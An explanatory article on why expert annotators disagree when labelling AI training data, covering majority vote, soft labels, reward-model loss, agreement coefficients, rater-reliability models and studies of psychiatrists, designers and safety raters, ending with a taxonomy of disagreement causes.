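# Recording why expert annotators disagree, and how hard they found it to agree, in AI training data

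## What majority vote keeps and what it discards

Data annotation means labeling examples for a machine learning system to learn from. An annotator, or rater, may mark a social media post as hateful, name the animal in a photograph, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Because anyone can make mistakes, dataset builders usually have several people label each item, then use an aggregation rule to combine their answers into one label or score. The most familiar rule is majority vote, which gives each item the single label that most of its raters chose. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a single label per item as the more common approach. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls majority vote standard for training chatbots on human preferences.

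Majority vote discards information, and for more than a decade researchers have proposed keeping more of it. The modest proposal is to store every rater's answer. A more ambitious one also records a disagreement category (a label for why the raters answered an item differently) and a consensus difficulty score (a number for how hard it was, or would be, for them to agree). These additions make most sense for experts, whose time is expensive and whose disagreements may be worth understanding. It is an open question whether they improve a model more than majority vote does. There is much more evidence about keeping every answer than about labelling the causes of disagreement, and a result in favour of keeping every answer does not show that the causes are worth recording.

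### Five clinicians and two replies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they take an antidepressant and asks how to stop. The developer has two candidate replies. Reply A warns against stopping suddenly and tells the user to see their prescriber before changing anything. Reply B discusses the user's reasons for wanting to stop, explains in general terms that people reduce a dose in steps, and mentions the prescriber at the end. Five clinicians compare the replies and vote 3 to 2 for A. Together, the prompt, the two replies and the clinicians' judgments of which is better form a preference pair.

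That vote can have different causes. The two clinicians who chose B may have read A too quickly and mistaken "do not stop suddenly" for "do not stop". This would be annotation error, because they would withdraw their answers on a second look.

In the missing-dose version, all five clinicians read carefully, but the user never gave the dose. Three picture someone who has taken a high dose for years, and they consider B risky for that person. The other two picture someone a few weeks into a low dose, and they find B adequate and more helpful. The request is underspecified because it lacks the information that would settle the disagreement.

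In the values version, the prompt states the dose, and all five annotators understand both replies and agree on the effects each would have. Three put caution first, while the other two give more weight to engaging with what the person asked and accept a little more risk to do so. Their disagreement is about values, so rereading would not resolve it.

The example is invented, but clinicians often disagree. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians sorted 112 written cases into levels of urgency, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual ratings in two chatbot datasets of preference pairs, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Raters disagreed about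 the better reply in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the items with high disagreement, which discards more than majority vote does.

### From votes to rewards

A soft label is a training target that keeps the share of raters who chose each answer, here 60% A and 40% B. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) computes it by dividing the votes for each answer by the total. The majority label is the answer with the largest share, so it can be recovered from the soft label, but the soft label can't be recovered from it. A soft label doesn't record who voted for what. With five raters, it is also only a rough estimate of how clinicians in general would split. If they were split exactly in half, a panel of five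 would still divide 3 to 2, one way or the other, in five cases out of eight.

Neither target contains the cause:

| Version | What would settle the split | Votes after that | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A second reading | 5 to 0 for A | A | 60% A, 40% B |
| Missing dose | The dose | 5 to 0, for A or for B depending on the dose | A | 60% A, 40% B |
| Values | Nothing in the prompt or the replies | 3 to 2 | A | 60% A, 40% B |

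To see what the choice of target does in training, one needs the usual link between votes and scores. Many developers first train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to score responses, and then use its scores to guide the training of the chatbot. The link is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB, then

P(A preferred) = logistic(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

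The probability that one reply is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that equal scores give a probability of one half, a large gap makes the higher-scoring reply very likely to win, and training amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

Write d for the gap and p for the recorded share of votes for A. Training lowers the loss

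−p ln(logistic(d)) − (1 − p) ln(1 − logistic(d))

The slope of this loss with respect to d is logistic(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the recorded share, at d = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a 3 to 2 vote kept as votes, p is 0.6 and the best-fit gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap is the same whether the developer enters one soft label or five separate votes. If the developer enters "A wins" instead, p is 1 and the slope is negative at every finite gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. A gap of 4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence in A, has a loss of 0.01 against the majority label and 1.85 against the votes, where the lowest possible loss is 0.67.

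This calculation treats one pair in isolation. A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of pairs, and training stops at some point, so the gap never becomes infinite, but training still pushes it wider. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) derives the same contrast for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A binary label drives the predicted preference towards 1, while a soft-label version of the loss stops at the vote share. The paper argues that stopping there is not ideal, because it forces the two replies in an evenly split pair towards equal likelihood, and proposes shrinking the training signal from such pairs.

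Bradley-Terry represents a 60% share as a small difference in worth between two replies, here 0.41. This fairly describes five clinicians who all find the choice close, but it is a poor description of the values version, where three may strongly prefer A and two may strongly prefer B, so that a small gap matches nobody's view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when preferences differ across groups, this kind of reward learning can act as a hidden rule for trading one group's preferences off against another's.

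The better training target depends on why the clinicians disagree. If the cause is a misreading, the majority label is closer to what they believe, and training on the soft label teaches the model a doubt that none of them holds on reflection. If the cause is a difference in values, the soft label is closer. If the cause is a missing dose, neither target is very useful, because the best response may be to ask for the dose and neither reply does so. Whether keeping the votes works better than majority vote in a given dataset should therefore depend, at least partly, on how common each cause is.

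### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually summarise disagreement across a whole dataset with an agreement coefficient, a statistic for how far raters agree. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who answered at random would sometimes coincide. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give the common form of the correction:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

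A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa compares two raters and calculates chance agreement by multiplying their rates of giving each possible answer, then adding up the products. If two clinicians compare 100 pairs, agree on 70, and each choose the more cautious reply 60 times, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. Krippendorff's alpha, in its version for unordered categories, instead calculates chance agreement by pooling everyone's answers and adding up the squares of the pooled rates.

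In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups when all raters see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters don't see every item.

When raters give numerical scores, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between items divided by the total variance. A value of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variation comes from differences between the items and the rest from the raters and leftover noise. Its variants differ in whether a rater who is harsh with every item counts as disagreeing.

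Measured agreement is often modest. Fleiss' kappa in the psychiatric triage study was 0.502. Zhang and colleagues report values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily.

However, labels can be good despite a low coefficient, or bad despite a high one. Passonneau and Carpenter point to data in which one answer is much more common than the rest. If two raters agree on 90% of items but each gives the common answer 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5% and the coefficient is slightly negative. Two raters who always give the same wrong answer score a perfect 1. A coefficient is also calculated only from the answers, so in the example of the five clinicians, the pair about the antidepressant contributes the same amount in all three versions.

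### The case for a single answer

A serious defence of majority vote goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one. The probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows. For example, if five clinicians are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

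The 84% is an average over every possible tally, though. When the vote is 3 to 2 for A, two votes on each side cancel, leaving one clinician's vote. If both replies were equally likely to be right before the vote, A is right with probability 0.7, the same as if the developer had asked only one clinician.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that secret ballots do not make votes independent, because voters who never influence one another may still share evidence, concepts and training. Clinicians, for example, learn from the same guidelines. A badly worded sentence in reply A can mislead several of them at once, and one more misreading would have given B the majority. Accounting for such common causes can restore independence, but it also exposes misleading cases, in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The entry concludes that the assumptions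 of independence and competence, in this form, are almost never justified together.

The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. The misreading version plausibly has one, but the missing-dose version has none until someone supplies the dose. The values version is less clear, because the same entry describes it as controversial whether attitudes other than beliefs can be correct at all.

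Condorcet's rule counts every voter equally, but raters differ in skill. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's reliability without an answer key. Their setting was also medical. Doctors recorded patient histories, and nobody knew the true responses. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, describes the model. Every item has a hidden true category, and each category occurs at some rate. Every rater has an error profile, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true category.

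The fitting procedure uses provisional estimates of the true categories to estimate the raters' error profiles, then uses those profiles to revise the category estimates. It repeats both steps until the results barely change.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which the result overturns a majority. Category 1 accounts for 20% of items and category 2 for 80%. Two mediocre raters answer 1. They give that answer to 75% and 65% of items that truly belong to category 1, but also to 40% and 30% of items that belong to category 2. The remaining rater answers 2, which this person does for 80% of true 2s and only 10% of true 1s. Multiplying the rates gives

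category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After rescaling, category 1 has a probability of 0.11 and category 2 has a probability of 0.89, even though annotators voted 2 to 1 for category 1.

How much this helps depends on the raters. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), checked several such models against expert answers on four datasets. On data from an online game with a few strong players and many weak ones, Dawid-Skene was 94% accurate and majority vote 88%. On judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 92% and 90%. On the two smallest datasets, the methods tied. In a simulation, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found an advantage of six to seven percentage points with some hostile annotators in the pool,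 and 3.0 to 3.5 points without them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) likewise finds meaningful gains from weighting when raters are independent and uneven in quality. A panel of vetted clinicians is probably less uneven than an online crowd, so weighting should help less there.

Dawid-Skene still assumes that each item has a true category. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the model is misspecified when quality is a matter of degree, as it surely is for chatbot replies. The model also treats differences in values as errors, so a clinician who consistently favours engagement on a panel that mostly favours caution will appear to have a high error rate. Nor does weighting correct a lapse by two normally reliable people, because their good record on other items gives their mistaken votes a high weight. Any rule that receives only the votes and the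 voters' identities, however sophisticated, must return the same result for all three versions of the antidepressant pair.

### Variation as information

The opposing school doubts that most disagreement is error. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing body of work that treats variation among labels as meaningful information. It separates two senses of "bias" that dataset builders tend to conflate, statistical deviation and prejudice. A rater far from the average is statistically biased, but may belong to the community a comment is about and understand the comment better than the other raters do. In that case, the average is prejudiced. Majority vote systematically removes such raters' answers, and adding more raters does not bring a minority view back.

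*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out that a model trained on collapsed labels learns to be certain about items on which people are divided. It also says that this variation "isn't noise", which is too strong as a general claim, and the misreading version is a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues offer the idea some support. They examined contested pairs by hand and traced most of the splits to causes such as taste and unclear prompts, and only a minority to rater error. But Fleisig and colleagues concede that inattentive raters and spam are real, and that perspectivist methods will see limited use until someone can maintain data quality without discarding disagreement. They mention mixing in control items so clear that no reasonable person could differ on them as one approach.

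Kraus and Kroll try to sort disagreement by task. They treat it as noise to remove when the task has one right answer, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, and as worth keeping when the task draws on people's own beliefs and experience, such as judging whether a remark is sexist. They add that even subjective tasks produce some ordinary mistakes. The antidepressant pair shows why sorting by task is not enough, because even a single pair of replies can produce any of the three kinds of split.

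Dataset builders make part of the choice about what to keep before anyone votes. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views and the dataset serves as a survey. A platform that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive ones. They argue that builders who never decide between the two end up with data that neither capture a range of beliefs nor apply one consistently.

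Agreement can depend heavily on annotators' instructions. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, while the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A control group had the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech but no further guidance, and its kappa was 0.15, so the high agreement depended on the full guidelines. Higher agreement does not make the labels more correct in any wider sense. Kraus and Kroll recall a study of television violence whose coders pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series.

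Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to chatbot training data in *The Empty Signifier Problem* and find both kinds. The builders of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web search, gave raters a video and detailed instructions to reduce label noise. Researchers at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. OpenAI researchers on an early summarisation project described judging summaries as subjective and, on the same page, discussed averaging away the "noise".

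If the five clinicians split 3 to 2 because their values differ, a prescriptive builder could treat the split as a gap in the guidelines and close it before the next round with a rule, for instance that caution comes first whenever a user asks about stopping a prescribed drug. A descriptive builder would keep the same vote as a finding about clinicians, although five people are far too few to represent a profession. Röttger and colleagues think a representative spread of views takes dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds. The descriptive builder also has a harder time if the split came from a misreading, because once raters are free to differ, a careless answer and a sincere one look the same in the data.

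## Finding out whether the experts' disagreement has structure

Before paying clinicians to explain their votes, a developer can check fairly cheaply whether their disagreement has a pattern to explain. A pilot batch of about a hundred items is enough for a first look, if every expert rates every item and rates a good share of them twice. From those ratings the developer can see whether each expert rates the same item consistently, whether some experts are simply stricter than others, whether the same people repeatedly side with each other, and whether disagreement is concentrated in particular kinds of item.

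### Asking the same expert twice

Suppose every clinician has an 80% chance of choosing reply A for some pair, and decides afresh each time. Two clinicians then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a single clinician who sees the pair twice repeats their first answer with the same probability. So if experts agree with one another about as often as they agree with themselves, their disagreement looks like noise. If they agree with themselves much more often, stable differences between them make them disagree.

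The comparison fails if experts remember their first answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score changed by more than a point. This is reassuring, but with only 24 repeats, 16 exact matches fit a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 82%. A hundred repeats would give a margin of about nine points either way.

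Experts can be much less consistent with themselves than this on some questions. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description* (2026), experts marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips and did part of the work twice. For the Italian descriptions, self-agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but 0.19 for a missing name. Someone who compared only different annotators might have concluded that they held different views about missing names.

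Repeating a random sample of items avoids a problem with repeating only the contested ones, which tend to look less contested the second time by chance alone. Two annotators re-rated 250 texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), including some that they had first scored more than 50 points apart. The correlation between them in the second round was 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. They may have converged, but random variation in the new scores would also have brought them closer together on many of the texts they had first scored far apart.

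Having annotators label the same item again catches slips better than misunderstandings. A clinician who misread "do not stop suddenly" once may misread it again, and the matching answers will then look like a settled opinion.

### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters give lower scores to everything. Suppose three of them score four replies from 1 to 5, and the developer then subtracts each rater's own mean:

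| Reply | A | B | C | A, adjusted | B, adjusted | C, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction reduces the average gap between two raters from 1.33 points to 0.33, so three-quarters of the apparent disagreement was difference in strictness. The main remaining disagreement is that C ranks reply 3 below reply 4, while A and B rank it above. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.28 in the version that counts strictness as disagreement and 0.67 in the version that ignores it. The subtraction also raises Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores from 0.08 to 0.69.

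*Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports an example from real data. Four raters scored product ideas from 148 student teams, and the raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Alpha was close to zero, yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. These differences in strictness did not distort the comparison between teams, because every rater scored every submission. They would have distorted it if a strict rater had scored half the teams and a lenient rater the other half.

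When raters see different items, the usual remedy is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates strictness and quality together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives it in this form:

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the item, ρ the strictness of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the given factor, and τ the difficulty of moving up from score c to the next one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a Rasch model to separate strictness from quality in human ratings of AI output. But one strictness value per rater may be too crude. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that a rater's strictness may vary with what they are rating, as it would for a clinician who is strict about drug advice and lenient about everything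 else.

With yes-or-no labels, annotators who differ in strictness have different thresholds for saying yes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell from 62% to 39% between two rounds when a new annotator joined. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), where annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mostly because of who had annotated which batch. But strictness is not always the main cause of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) trace only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' grades to it in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

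Preference pairs largely avoid this problem, since a harsh rater is harsh on both replies. But a clinician can still consistently prefer one kind of reply, such as the more cautious one.

### Camps and kinds of item

After removing differences in strictness, the developer can correlate the leftover scores for every pair of raters. If there are camps, some raters will correlate with one another and not with the rest. Any panel will show some pattern of this kind by chance, so it is safer to identify the camps on half of the items and test them on the other half. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes an automatic method that sorts annotators into clusters and estimates a separate scale for each cluster of how racist each text is. The panel has to be large enough, because with three raters and a yes-or-no question, every disagreement is two against one and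 makes one rater look like an outlier.

To see whether some types of item are more contested, the developer can compare average disagreement between types, then shuffle the type labels among the items many times and count how often a difference as large appears by chance. The answer may depend on the question format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, both by scoring each response separately and by choosing between the two. The same two people judged a given pair in both formats. The amount they disagreed in one format was only weakly correlated with the amount they disagreed in the other (0.2). Two annotators give only a rough measure of how contested an item is, which alone would lower the correlation. Still, it seems unwise to call an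 item contested after asking about it in only one format.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement in a setting much like the antidepressant example. They wrote messages from fictional users with mental health problems and collected 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating by going through the scales, practising on other replies and discussing where they differed. Each then scored every reply on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Two factors concerned the severity and likelihood of harm, and the others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability.

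Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help when needed. Alpha there was −0.203, worse than chance. One psychiatrist, Rater C, scored 332 of the 360 replies (92%) as 2, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

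The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found that each had a different clinical outlook. Rater A put safety first and asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether a reply would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help. Rater C stressed cultural context and wanted chatbots to be explicit about what they were. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different principles rather than measurement error, and that an average of the three scores represents nobody's clinical judgment.

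The coefficients alone aren't enough to support that conclusion, because both alpha and the version of the ICC that the researchers chose count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. On boundaries, the three psychiatrists' mean scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13. If each had given their own mean to every reply, the scores would lie an average of 0.69 points from the three-rater mean. The actual average distance was 0.76 for Grok-4's replies and 0.92 for GPT-5's, so constant differences in strictness could account for most of it.

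Fixed differences can also make alpha negative. If A gives every reply a 4 and C gives every reply a 2, their scores for the same reply always differ by 2 points, but two scores drawn at random from the whole pool often come from the same person and do not differ. Observed disagreement is then greater than chance disagreement, although neither rater has distinguished one reply from another. In the actual scores, C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so Jafari and colleagues' point that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies A scored 4 adds little.

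A strict rater can be applying a principled standard. In the interview, Rater C described reserving high marks for replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Because this standard describes the rater and not individual replies, a developer could record it in a single sentence. Attaching a disagreement category to each of the 332 replies would add almost nothing.

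Strictness also varied by factor. Rater C had the lowest mean on boundaries and empathy, but the highest on severity and likelihood of harm, at 4.73 and 4.78. The paper's discussion interprets these high scores as C seeing the most harm, and treats this as a sign of a unified outlook. But its rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C judged the replies less harmful than the other two raters did. Correcting for strictness would therefore require a separate mean for each rater on each factor.

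No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, as the researchers acknowledge, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was noise. It also had only one psychiatrist per outlook, and a second safety-first psychiatrist might have disagreed with A as often as C did. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have rationalized their choices. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, but an even split could come from two firm camps or from psychiatrists who were all unsure.

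The evidence on item types is a little better, because a constant gap in strictness adds about the same amount of disagreement to every type and so wouldn't explain much of a difference between them. According to the abstract, the experts disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In the paper's table, however, replies that might reinforce hallucinations rank slightly higher, with an average distance from the mean of 0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicidal ideation, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but that p-value is too low if the researchers chose the two categories after seeing the ranking. Seven of the ten most contested replies concerned suicide or self-harm. It seems plausible that psychiatrists disagree more about the gravest cases, but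 the difference is small, at about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

### Would a sharper rubric settle the boundaries dispute?

In adjudication, a person or panel reviews the conflicting scores and decides what to record. Jafari and colleagues expect this to produce false consensus. Their psychiatrists had already calibrated, and longer discussion might only show how readily people conform. To agree on boundaries, one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical outlook. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," yet adjudication assumes there is a correct answer for the panel to discover.

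The rubric for boundaries gives some reason to doubt this. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. It scores 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. Many replies presumably never mention being an AI but also avoid diagnosing anyone and suggest seeing a professional. Such a reply meets half of the description for each score. Rater C based the score on the missing disclaimer, while Rater A thought it sufficient that a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This looks like guideline ambiguity, a gap in the rules that lets careful raters apply them differently.

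A sharper rubric could have separate questions about whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it oversteps into diagnosis, and whether it recommends care when warranted. The psychiatrists would probably agree on most of the answers. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

New wording would not settle whether a chatbot *ought* to remind users what it is, and A and C might never agree about that. The developer would have to decide, but could set one policy instead of deciding 360 times. The argument against adjudication is stronger for empathy, where A and C differed by 1.24 points on average and the rubric has no gap this obvious. The researchers recommend measuring agreement on each factor before choosing how to combine scores, and they concede that further calibration might have helped.

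### Designers, and safety experts against a crowd

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern in *TASTE*, a study of graphic designers. They recruited two panels of five professional designers to rank images from four AI models. The designers judged nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, using 80 prompts per criterion. Agreement was weak but well above chance. Kendall's tau, the share of image pairs that two designers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged between 0.10 and 0.22.

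To look for factions, Zhu and colleagues counted cycles, in which the majority prefers image 1 to image 2, image 2 to image 3, and image 3 to image 1. Random rankings by five people produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts. The designers' rankings produced one for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and the rate was significantly below chance on four of the nine criteria. The researchers conclude that the designers had a weak shared taste with individual noise, and that there were no factions.

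This test can miss the most obvious kind of faction. If three designers share one ranking and two share the reverse, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. The positive average tau rules out that extreme case but not a milder one. If tau were 0.4 between designers in the same camp and zero between camps, the average over all ten pairs would be 4 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.16, close to the study's average for overall preference.

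The pair-by-pair comparison is more informative. In one panel, one designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria and never in the most-agreeing pair. In the other panel, one designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on three of four criteria. The researchers think that such a designer raises disagreement throughout without forming a faction. This probably explains much of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because 47% of all comparisons split 3 to 2 and each of those splits has two dissenters.

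Among both the psychiatrists and the designers, one person rated differently from the rest. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrist and found a clinical standard behind the ratings. Zhu and colleagues report no interviews or repeat ratings, and suggest giving the designer's ratings less weight in training or arranging a second round of annotation. They may be right, but the designer could equally have a consistent taste that the other four did not share.

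When experts disagree with non-experts, much of the difference can again come from different thresholds. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from trust-and-safety experts, who typically write the rules for safety raters, with those of 104 crowd raters in the United States. Every crowd rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

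The experts called 50% of the conversations unsafe and the crowd majority 24%. The two therefore had to differ on at least 26% of conversations, so the difference in threshold accounts for most of the 34% on which they disagreed. It doesn't explain their disagreement about company policy, since both groups cited breaches at similar rates but often in different conversations. The correlation between them was 0.39, against 0.70 for political content. The experts' knowledge of the policies may explain this. Agreement also varied by topic and was lowest on gendered and sexist conversations. The crowd's answers there were fairly consistent, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. The crowd raters' age, gender and ethnicity made little difference to how well they matched the experts. Each conversation had only one expert label, so these data don't show how often the experts would have disagreed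 among themselves.

### When a vote is enough

These checks suggest a rule for choosing what to do after the pilot:

| Pilot result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The question has a right answer, and experts agree with one another about as often as with themselves | Use majority vote |
| The same, but some experts are clearly more reliable than others | Use a reliability-weighted vote |
| Experts differ mainly in strictness | Correct for it, then combine the scores |
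| The dispute centres on one factor or one passage of the rubric | Rewrite it and run the pilot again |
| One expert stands apart | Collect repeat ratings and ask for reasons before reducing that person's weight |
| Experts stand by their answers and still disagree about particular items | Keep every vote and consider disagreement categories |

No standard cutoff exists for "about as often". The clinicians in the psychiatric triage study agreed with one another 63% of the time. If they had matched their own earlier answers 65% of the time, there would be little stable disagreement to record, and at 90% there would be a lot. The developer should also calculate the margin of error, which will be wide in a small pilot.

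A weighted vote needs one more check, because its weights depend on how well the model fits the data. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) tested the Dawid-Skene model on dental X-rays and on judgments about whether one sentence implies another. The model failed goodness-of-fit tests, while a model that also let items differ in difficulty and related respects passed. A developer can run a similar test by simulating votes from the fitted model and comparing them with the real votes. If the simulated experts split 3 to 2 much less often than the real ones, the model does not capture something about the items or the experts, and the weighted vote is not yet a safe substitute for the individual answers.

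## Choosing the categories

When experts disagree about an item and stand by their answers, a developer who wants to record why they disagree needs a list of reasons to choose from. Researchers have published at least eight such lists since 2022, most of them to explain disagreement about one kind of data, such as offensive tweets. A list can therefore be accurate without helping a developer decide what to do with an item.

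### Why raters split over chatbot replies

The list closest to the antidepressant example comes from Zhang and colleagues. They read 100 randomly chosen contested pairs from each of their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, identified ten causes of disagreement, and grouped them into four classes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | The user asks the chatbot to act as a database server. One reply describes the server, and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
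| Response style | Verbosity | On whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one reply has 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | One reply compares two styles of hot pot in a numbered list, the other under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat suit readers with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% |
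| Refusals | Safety; capabilities; complying versus refusing; one refusal versus another | On physically disciplining a pet, one reply objects and the other lists ways to do it | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |
| Errors | A reply contains mistakes, invented facts or broken output | A reply recommends the wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because a pair could have several causes. With a sample of 100, a figure like 38% has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the order of the smaller causes is uncertain. The frequencies also depend on the prompts. Refusals are a more common cause in MultiPref, which includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness.

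Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would find the same causes. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two people counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62 with MASI, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets. For example, if one person records verbosity and another records verbosity and format, MASI multiplies the share of causes they have in common, 1/2, by 2/3 because one set contains the other. The similarity is 1/3, where exact matching would give 0.

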